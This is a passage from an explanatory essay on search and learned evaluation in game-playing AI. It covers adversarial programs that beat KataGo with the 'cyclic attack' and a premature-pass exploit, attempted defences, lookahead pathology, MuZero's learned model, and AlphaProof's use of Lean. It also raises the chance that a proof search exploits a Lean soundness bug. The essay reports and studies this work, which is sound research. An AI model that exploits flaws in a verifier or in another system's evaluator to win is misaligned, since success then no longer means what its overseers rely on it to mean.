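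They then cut the formula version to 81,000 nodes as well. Its failure rate on recommended moves rose to 4.4%, and on board transformations it rose from 1.2% to 12.4%. They call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluator. It is also a warning against using consistency to judge evaluators, since the cruder one looked better as long as it had fifty times more search behind it. (Stockfish reports certain wins and losses more readily than Leela, so the two programs' rates are not comparable.)

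All these rates are for positions that were not selected for difficulty. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It starts with 1,000 random boards, favours those whose scores change most under a half-turn, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. Against Leela at 1,600 nodes, it increased only the rate of large failures, by as much as ninefold over random sampling. Differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% of positions to 0.09%, while differences above 0.05 became less common. A low average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate search for failures will find.

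### A ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

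The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a player gets no points for territory in which enemy stones remain, even if those stones are certain to be captured. KataGo, playing without search, passed while such stones were still on the board, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary.

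The second adversary found a strategy called the cyclic attack. It places a small, weak group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo could remove the danger at any time by capturing the weak stones in the middle, as a human amateur would. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

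For most of such a game, KataGo typically put its winning chance above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Search made the attack less reliable but did not stop it:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Even that much search fails, probably because the ring is still there in nearly every position it examines. The network repeats the same mistake in each of them, so averaging does not cancel it. Only lines that reach the capture return a different score.

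The adversary counts against the idea that exploiting a strong composite must take great effort. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Finding the attack took 2,223 GPU-days of training, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but using it takes far less. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

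In its defeats, KataGo's search still favoured moves with a high estimated result, but the estimates were wrong. The losses therefore do not show that it stopped pursuing the win. A composite can be coherent by its own scores and still lose, and an observer who looked only at how well its choices fitted those scores would miss the problem. The game's result exposes the problem, and it was also the signal that trained the adversary. The win condition that made KataGo strong was thus also useful for finding its weakness.

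### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

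Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, and added two of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table gives the best result an adversary achieved against each defended program at 65,536 visits per move. The last column compares the total computing used to produce the adversary, including its earlier versions, with that used to produce its target.

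| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, relative to target's |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 26% |
| A different network architecture | 78% | 467% |

The first defence was also vulnerable to an unrelated attack. One adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits against a network from December 2023 by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it. Giving up the stones would not have benefited KataGo even without this rule. The network had trained under the rule, and its input even included the forbidden moves.

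For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new network won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on, but the final network remained vulnerable to the next adversary. The hardening also reduced ordinary playing strength. The original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

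For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points on the board directly. They were testing Wu's suggestion that a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. The new program reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable. Because the transformer had received little training, the adversary used much more computing in total, but adapting the old adversary took less computing than training the transformer. Even without adaptation, the old adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

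Architecture may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But those games came from the original attack. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against a known attack, yet their defences failed when the adversary could adapt.

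The adaptations varied the size and position of the rings and the shapes formed by the stones inside them. These differences are subtle to a human player, and the same reply works against all of them. The defended networks had practised on many rings without learning a principle that applied to new ones.

### Rare failures and older networks

These errors don't make Leela or KataGo unreliable in normal use. Most of Leela's scores passed every check. Go players had been using KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Their adversary had advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks, because it could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit and KataGo did not learn from its losses.

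More search does help, sometimes a lot. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defences also helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that new attacks took more computing to find than the attack on the undefended KataGo. The evidence is against a quick fix, but Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

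A low failure rate is reassuring only if the positions keep arising in the same way. Dangerous rings almost never arise in games between ordinary players, but an opponent who profits from them will bring them about in most games, so the old failure rate no longer applies.

The figures also come from older versions of these programs. Fluri and colleagues tested versions of Leela and Stockfish that were current in early 2023, and the attacked KataGo networks date from June 2022 to May 2024. Training has continued since then, and in April 2026 KataGo announced a new, very strong large network and began to use it in the project. The win rates above don't measure how often a newly trained adversary would beat that network.

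### Why correctly scored games leave gaps

KataGo's training games had no scoring errors that could explain the rings. The gap comes from the positions on which the network learned. Leaving aside the other parts of training, the value estimate improves by reducing an average:

average error = Σ d(s) × (z − v(s))²

As before, v is the network's value and z is the game's result. The new term, d(s), is position s's share of the training data. If d(s) is zero, v(s) can be anything without affecting the average.

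Suppose the network gives a position the value +0.98, equivalent to a 99% chance of winning, and the player goes on to lose. The squared error is (−1 − 0.98)² = 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. If such positions make up one in ten million of the training data, they add only about 0.0000004 to the average squared error. Training therefore does little to correct the network's evaluation of them, however badly it misjudges each one.

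Most middle-game positions are new to the network, but it usually scores them well because they resemble others it has learned from. Ground truth therefore corrects the positions that play reaches and any others that the network treats in the same way. The rings fell outside both groups, and some variants remained outside them after the repairs.

Self-play can keep such positions from arising in training. Both players use the same network, so if it overrates the safety of a ring, the player who could attack the ring overrates it too. The attacking moves get low scores, the search neglects them, and the game ends without testing the ring, so the network doesn't get the games that would correct its mistake. Tseng and colleagues have ruled out convolutional networks as the cause and now consider self-play a likely one, though they have not proved it. Wu's repair is good evidence for part of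 this account, since starting fewer than one game in a thousand from ring positions was enough to defeat the original adversary.

In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training visits only a tiny part of the game. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives an example from Leela in which White can advance a pawn in a balanced position. Leela's network scores the resulting position at 0.004, almost exactly even, but the objective score is about −0.82, close to lost for White. Ordinary search selects another move and does not visit the position, so self-play never produces a result that contradicts the network's score.

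Joshi's remedy is to make the search assume a weaker opponent. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops improving the opponent's choices and samples from those it has so far. Moves that work only against a careless reply then look attractive, and the program plays into positions that its network initially misjudges. In the example, it advances the pawn and plays out the consequences. Joshi showed that this changes which positions arise in self-play and expects training on them to repair the network, but did not train one to confirm it.

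Even a visited position can receive a misleading label. Kong and colleagues studied Connect Four, where an exact solver gives the true value of every position. They looked at 814 positions from AlphaZero-style self-play in which the player to move would lose against perfect play. In 117 of them (14%), that player won because the opponent erred. The result was correct for the game but wrong as a label for the position. A weakness that both sides share will produce such labels repeatedly.

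Their experiments with Chomp show that a correction can be narrow. After extra training on the solver's best moves, one program played 60 complete games on a 10-by-11 board without a mistake, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. They suggest that perfect play never reaches many such positions, so a program that learns to play perfectly from the starting position gets little practice in them.

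If unvisited positions are the problem, choosing better starting positions should help. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it does in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*. They define the *regret* of a position as the average squared difference between the search's estimates from that point on and the game's final result. Their program stores high-regret positions and begins some of its later games from them. In a 9×9 Go program that had almost stopped improving, this method raised the win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary self-play and restarts from randomly chosen earlier positions brought no improvement.

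The rules and scoring were the same in all three cases, so the gain came from the choice of starting positions. The method can still miss a weakness like the rings, because it picks those positions from the program's own games and search trees. It also needs finished games, because regret is calculated by comparing estimates with the final result, and there is no way to identify the wrong estimates without that result.

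## Invented games and MuZero: what else search depends on

In the tests on Leela and KataGo, more search generally made the programs more consistent and harder to beat, even where it could not remove their errors. An exact win condition does not guarantee this benefit. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered games that have exact rules and always produce a winner, but in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. The early work concerned minimax search, the method Stockfish uses, which carries back the score of the best line instead of an average.

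### A game of cutting boards

The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented a simple game in which the effect occurs. The board is a grid of squares, each marked as a win for one of the two players. The first player cuts the board vertically into equal strips, keeps one and discards the rest. The second player does the same with horizontal cuts. They take turns until one square remains, and the player it is marked for wins. An obvious evaluator is the share of remaining squares marked as wins for a given player.

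Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two ways of marking the board. On a scattered board, each square gets an independent random mark. On a clustered board, every possible move in the game gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square's mark depends on whether the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Squares reached by nearly the same moves therefore tend to have the same mark. Both versions use the same moves, winning rule and evaluator.

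The table gives the share of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, seven moves from the end of the game. Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games, and guessing would score 50%.

| Moves of search | Scattered board, 2 strips per cut | Scattered board, 5 strips | Clustered board, 5 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
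| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With five strips on a scattered board, each extra move of search brought the program closer to guessing, until the search came within one move of the end. At that point the evaluator's score identifies the winner, so the program always chooses correctly. A program limited to five moves of search would have done better searching only one. Deeper search never hurt on the clustered board, even though the win condition there was just as exact.

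### Two options, each misjudged one time in ten

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) uses a short calculation to explain how search can add errors. A player has two options, and an evaluator calls each one a win or a loss, with an independent 0.1 probability of being wrong about each. The evaluator would have the same probability of error if applied directly to the player's current position. A search that looks one move ahead instead calls the current position a win if at least one option looks like a win.

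- If both options lose, a single mistake is enough to make the position look won. The probability of error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
- If exactly one option wins, the position looks lost only when the evaluator misjudges the winning option and gets the losing one right. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- If both options win, the evaluator has to misjudge both. The probability is 0.1² = 0.01.

Search filters out error when there are several good options and nearly doubles it when there are none. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that any interesting game must contain positions with no good options, because otherwise the player to move could lose only on purpose.

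Over two moves, the search's error depends on how many of the opponent's replies win. Suppose that both of the player's options lose, and that the opponent has two replies to each. If both replies win for the opponent, the search misjudges each option with probability 0.01, and its error for the whole position is 1 − 0.99² = 0.02. If only one reply wins, the figures are 0.09 and 1 − 0.91² = 0.17. When the same patterns continue for four moves, the error falls to about 0.001 in the first case and rises to 0.26 in the second. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from how the wins and losses are arranged.

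The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true of real evaluators. An evaluator that misjudges a position usually misjudges the positions that follow from it too. If the errors for the two options always occurred together, both the 0.19 and the 0.01 would become 0.1, and search would leave the error rate unchanged. KataGo's errors came close to this when it misjudged the rings.

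An error shared by all the positions being compared can also be harmless. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment on chess endings with a king and rook against a king, in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate but the moves better. The evaluator's bias was similar for all the positions at the edge of the search, so it didn't change their order, and the choice of move depends only on that order.

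### Branching, similarity and fineness

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) uses several families of invented games to study how three factors affect the likelihood of lookahead pathology.

The first is branching, the number of options in each position. With ten losing options instead of two, the probability that at least one looks like a win rises from 0.19 to 0.65. Likewise, the more bad trips a trip planner scores, the more likely it is to rate at least one as good. This effect contributes to over-optimisation of learned scores.

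Another factor is local similarity, or how closely the true values of nearby positions agree. It distinguishes Nau's clustered boards from his scattered ones. Where nearby positions have similar values, a player with one winning reply usually has several, and the low error of 0.01 offsets the high error of 0.19.

The last factor is how many different scores the evaluator can give. An evaluator with few possible scores produces ties, which the program has to break at random. Nau's 1983 paper proves that under certain conditions, if there are enough options per position, the probability that all of them tie for the top score approaches 1 as the search deepens.

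Search is most likely to do harm in games with many options, dissimilar neighbours and coarse scores. None of these properties follows from having a win condition.

### A perfect evaluator and a worse choice

AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations it collects, so results about minimax might not apply to it. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, investigated UCT, a widely used Monte Carlo tree search that has no policy to suggest moves. Its exploration bonus for a move is

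U = c × √(log(visits to the position) / visits to the move)

*Critical win-loss games* are an invented family of games in which every position is a win for one player or the other with perfect play. If the player to move is losing, every option loses. If the player to move is winning, the program that generates the game picks one option at random and makes it a win. Each remaining option then loses with probability γ, the *critical rate*. At γ = 0 neither player can make a mistake, while at γ = 1 a player in a winning position has only one winning move.

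Their theorem covers γ = 1 and a search of N positions. It states that lookahead pathology occurs whenever

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

even if the evaluator returns the true value of every position. For N = 100 the bound is about 330, which is enormous when the scores themselves run only from 0 to 1. With such a constant, the exploration bonus outweighs any difference in score, and the search fills the tree evenly, level by level.

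Exploring moves evenly is harmful here because good and bad moves lead to increasingly similar mixtures of positions. In a game with two options per position, 100% of the positions one step after the first player's winning move are truly won for that player, compared with 50% one step after the losing move. The shares are 50% and 25% after two steps and 37.5% and 31.25% after four, with the gap halving at every step. Most positions in an evenly filled tree are at its deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal as the tree grows.

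Every evaluation in this search is correct, so the error comes entirely from averaging them. Minimax with the same evaluator would pick the right move. In chess, averaging cancels some of an evaluator's errors, but here it obscures the difference between winning and losing.

The bound on c is stricter than necessary, since Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw the problem at much lower values in experiments. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. The games were 50 moves deep, so the searches rarely reached a terminal state. To imitate a realistic evaluator, they sampled scores that Stockfish gives to winning and losing chess positions.

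At γ = 1, longer searches chose worse moves at every setting tested. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many options and the search explored evenly, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax also got worse with depth in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. But UCT showed little sign of the problem in Pearl's board-cutting game, although memory limits restricted that test to small boards. A search method that avoids the problem in one game may therefore still have it in another.

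### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess looks dangerous by this standard. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for chess positions 10 and 36 half-moves into the game, using a deep Stockfish search to approximate the true values. In 40–50% of the positions, the rate was above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

These estimates probably understate how forgiving chess is. They ignore draws and use only the sign of Stockfish's score, so a move that turns a slight advantage into a slight disadvantage counts as losing, even if both positions would be drawn with perfect play. But they still rule out the idea that most chess positions offer plenty of good moves.

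Chess programs succeed with search partly because a move usually changes the board only a little. Nau argued that the positions a player can reach in one move therefore tend to be similar in strength, as on his clustered boards. Many of the critical positions may also be easy for search, for instance when the wrong moves immediately lose a piece and the evaluator can detect the loss.

Chess games can also end early. Pearl showed that in one class of games, an evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with every extra move of search to prevent pathology. Adding early endings at random throughout the game removed the problem. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* similarly reports that search becomes reliable in a pathological game once the chance that a position ends the game exceeds a threshold. So a win condition helps search partly because search can reach positions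 where the game is over.

AlphaZero's policy gives it additional protection by steering most simulations towards a few promising moves, instead of spreading them evenly as in Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem.

The 1988 article *Minimaxing* concluded that pathology does not occur in practice because the assumptions behind it do not hold in realistic settings. Nau and colleagues later found exceptions in all three of the real games they tested. Deeper search helps in chess as a whole. It also helped overall in the chess endings, but it gave worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, according to Zuckerman and colleagues' summary. In a version of the African game Kalah, with rules modified to make the experiment easier, deeper search led to worse decisions throughout the game when there were enough options per turn.

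### MuZero's learned rules

Every program discussed so far has been given the exact effect of each move. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has to learn these effects, yet it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. The first part of its network turns the program's observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third estimates the policy and value, as AlphaZero's network does.

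MuZero's training compares predicted rewards with real ones, predicted values with targets built from real rewards and later searches, and predicted policies with the search's visit counts. Real outcomes therefore still correct the evaluator during training, although the hidden states do not have to correspond to actual boards. During search, however, MuZero has only its own prediction of what happens, whereas AlphaZero can use the rules to detect a checkmate.

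In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what search contributes to MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari video games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and the control of three simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

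| Where the program uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead to set training targets) | 46.7% |
| Setting the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. By the end of training, the policy had learned much of what the searches had found and could often do without them. Searching at test time made a large difference only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing a jointed arm upright. Training often didn't require deep search either, since looking just two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Such a system may therefore behave consistently because of past search, even when it is no longer searching.

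Searching more during the test did not reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, more than any of these programs had used in training, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual amount. Replacing the learned rules with an exact simulator raised the median only about 2 points above the usual program's, so errors in the learned rules were not the only obstacle.

Hamrick and colleagues showed the evaluator's role by replacing the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move whether or not the policy recommends it. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, trying all five moves and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy with no search at all. They attribute this to larger errors in the values of moves that the policy rates as unlikely, because the network has had little training on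 what follows them. A search that tries every move and takes the highest value will often pick one of these errors. The original tree search had avoided them because the policy steered it away from those moves.

The learned rules have a similar weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards its model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the kinds of sequences MuZero usually chose. Predictions were also worse for sequences it was less likely to choose.

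Errors in MuZero's learned model limit how much it can improve by planning. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors in evaluating the better behaviour that MuZero learned later. If a model does not predict that a better plan will succeed, searching more thoroughly with that model will not find the plan.

He and colleagues tested this by letting the search explore freely, without the policy's guidance. To isolate the learned model, they also replaced the value estimates with random continuations inside it. Free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy guided the search, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy alone.

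Neither study contradicts MuZero's success at board games. The experiments by He and colleagues included no board games, and in those by Hamrick and colleagues, Go was one of the two tasks in which search remained important after training. But both studies weaken the case for treating search as an independent check on a flawed network. MuZero's policy, values and model are all trained on the same experience and tend to be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations. Its search is most reliable for plans that resemble what the program already does, so it is poorly suited to revealing mistakes in the program's usual behavior.

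### The structure of practical tasks

Some evidence comes from tasks that have exact rules and a definite goal but no opponent. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on finding routes across a map, treats lookahead pathology as a practical problem in that field, not just a theoretical one. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study that found some degree of the pathology in over 90% of route-finding problems. In the 8-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles into order, deeper search was worse in 19.7% of positions.

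Search can also fail on a practical task when the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2024), in *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, prove this for logic puzzles with an exact checker. They combine several puzzles into one, so that an attempt passes only if every part is right. Each part begins with a yes-or-no choice that must be correct, but the evaluator cannot yet determine whether it is.

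For 20 puzzles of 20 variables each, Pinon and colleagues' simplified learning search needs at least 2¹⁹ attempts on average, or about 520,000, even if each puzzle would be easy on its own. A failed attempt does not show which of the 20 choices was wrong. Standard solvers for such puzzles avoid the problem by using the fact that the parts are separate. The researchers believe the difficulty extends to AlphaZero's kind of learning, but their proof covers only the simplified algorithm.

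Open-ended tasks have some features that may hurt search and others that may help it. An agent writing a policy paper has a practically unlimited number of options, and the model that grades its drafts may use a scale of only one to five. But two drafts that differ by a sentence are usually about equally good, so local similarity is high. Local similarity is lower in software, where one wrong character can stop a program from running, but automatic tests can catch such a mistake early, much as a quick checkmate does in chess. These comparisons are only analogies, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology they found arises in real-world applications of Monte Carlo tree search.

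They recommend that anyone using such a search first plot its performance against the amount of search. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, and so can a shopkeeper willing to wait for the accounts. For the policy paper, someone would first have to judge which drafts were really better. The evaluator's own scores cannot replace that judgement, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score, even when the new winner is a worse draft.

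## AlphaProof and the exact verifier

Proving theorems is closer to open-ended work than playing Go is, because there is no complete list of possible next steps and no limit on how long a proof may be. But a computer can check a finished proof almost without error. DeepMind combined such a checker with AlphaZero's methods in AlphaProof, which searches for proofs as AlphaZero searches for moves. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

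### How Lean checks a proof

The checker is Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research in 2013. By 2025 its shared library, Mathlib, contained over two million lines of mathematics, as Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*.

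In Lean, a user writes a statement and then builds its proof with commands called *tactics*. Each tactic changes the *proof state*, which consists of hypotheses (what the proof may assume) and goals (what it still has to show). A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof against the basic rules of logic. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof that results. Provided the kernel has no bugs, this makes Lean an *exact verifier*, a program that decides without error whether an output meets a formal criterion.

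The table follows a proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

| Tactic | Hypotheses | Goals left | Further steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | if "P and Q", then "Q and P" | 3 |
| Assume the condition | P and Q | Q and P | 2 |
| Split the goal | P and Q | Q, and separately P | 1 for each |
| Use the hypothesis on each goal | P and Q | none | 0 |

### Searching for a proof

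AlphaProof treats a proof state as a position and a tactic as a move. Its network has 3 billion parameters and, like AlphaZero's, returns a policy and a value. The policy suggests six tactics at a time, written as text. The value estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new proof state, and the search discards any tactic that fails. As in AlphaZero, the search divides its effort between tactics that look promising and tactics it has rarely tried.

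The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. In the example above, the starting state has a value of −3. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof must prove all of them, and the split takes the value of the part with the longest proof. Suppose one tactic leaves two parts that need five steps each, and another leaves one part that needs one step and another that needs nine. Both leave ten steps in total, but the first split has a value of −5 and the second −9, so the search favours the first. Within a split, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because proving the easy parts is useless if the hard one has no proof.

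AlphaProof also handles a simple form of the two-wordings problem. If two tactics lead to states that differ only in the names and order of their hypotheses, the search merges those states and gives them one score. Logically equivalent states that differ in other ways remain separate, and the network may still score them inconsistently.

AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state until it finds a proof or uses up its budget, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to each move. If AlphaProof's network evaluates a state incorrectly, the search loses time, but KataGo lost the game when it made that kind of error about a ring of stones.

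### Eighty million statements to practise on

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different statements to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model made several attempts at each of about 1 million problems, producing around 80 million formal statements.

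Many of the translations were wrong. In a test before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator got 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems right on a single attempt, and only a third of those in combinatorics. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. In the main stage of training, AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs of the translated statements, and the network learned from the searches that succeeded. This stage took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Afterwards AlphaProof needed much less search. It solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with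 far more simulations.

When ordinary search fails on a problem, AlphaProof can focus further training on that problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trains on these and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time. The table shows the share of problems it solved in two collections it had not trained on, one of past Olympiad problems other than geometry and one from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

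| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The rows use very different amounts of computing, so they can't be used to compare efficiency, but they show that training on variants solved problems that 12 hours of search had not. KataGo's developer used a similar remedy against the ring attack. AlphaProof can train on variants of any problem because Lean checks every attempt without human help.

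Even at the largest budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad's combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Lean checks proofs with the same exactness in both subjects, so an exact verifier does not guarantee that a search will find a proof.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. Experts translated the problems into a formal language by hand.

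AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six problems, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem.

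AI has since gone much further. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses Anthropic's 13-million-line machine-generated formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Lean compared with the rules of Go

In AlphaZero, the win condition defines the objective, scores finished games in the search and labels the training data. Lean serves all three purposes in AlphaProof, but it differs from the rules of Go when an attempt fails.

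| Job | Go | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Define success | The rules determine who has won | Lean accepts a complete proof |
| End a line of search | A finished game returns an exact score, which the search averages with others | A complete proof ends the whole search |
| Label training data | Every finished game labels its positions, for winner and loser | Proofs and disproofs label their steps |
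| Settle a failed attempt | A loss is a definite result | A search that runs out of time gives no result |

A complete proof in Lean needs no further support, whereas a line of play in Go that ends in a win proves little by itself, since the opponent may choose another reply. More search can't make a complete proof worse, so proof search avoids the main danger in the invented games, where looking further ahead could replace a good choice with a bad one.

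Lean also imposes an unusually strong kind of coherence. AlphaProof's network might estimate that a statement and its negation are each three steps from a proof, in which case at least one estimate must be wrong. But AlphaProof cannot get proofs of both accepted unless Lean or its axioms are flawed. In Leela, more search made contradictions rarer but did not rule them out.

This coherence comes from the checker and does not depend on tree search. Yao gave language models 423 specifications for small programs and asked for code with a Lean proof that it met the specification. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% within 50 model calls by repeatedly revising its work using Lean's feedback, without tree search. One form of tree search, also checked by Lean, was cheaper and solved a wider range of tasks of intermediate difficulty, but repeated revision did better on the hardest tasks.

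Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could allow an invalid proof to pass. A program that searches for anything Lean will accept might find and exploit such a bug, much as KataGo's adversary exploited the rings. AlphaProof's designers therefore run every finished proof through a standard copy of Lean and confirm that it uses only three commonly accepted axioms. This protects against loopholes in the training software, but not against a bug in Lean's kernel.

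### When the search finds nothing

If AlphaProof finds no proof, the statement may be false, or the search may have missed a proof. A few statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms.

Unlimited search would solve chess but would not fully solve this problem, because proofs have no maximum length. A program that checked every possible proof in turn would eventually find a valid one if it existed, but otherwise it could run forever without showing that none exists.

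The missing result also affects training. A Go program learns from the loser's positions as well as the winner's. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its network trains only on states from which a proof succeeded, never on states labelled as dead ends. The network learns how long successful proofs are, which is only an indirect guide to whether a proof exists.

Disproof fills part of the gap, since a disproof is a proof of the statement's negation and Lean checks it in the same way. During training, AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement in a randomly chosen half of its attempts. Each success proves the original statement false, so AlphaProof stops working on it. During the main training, the share of statements it had neither proved nor disproved fell steadily.

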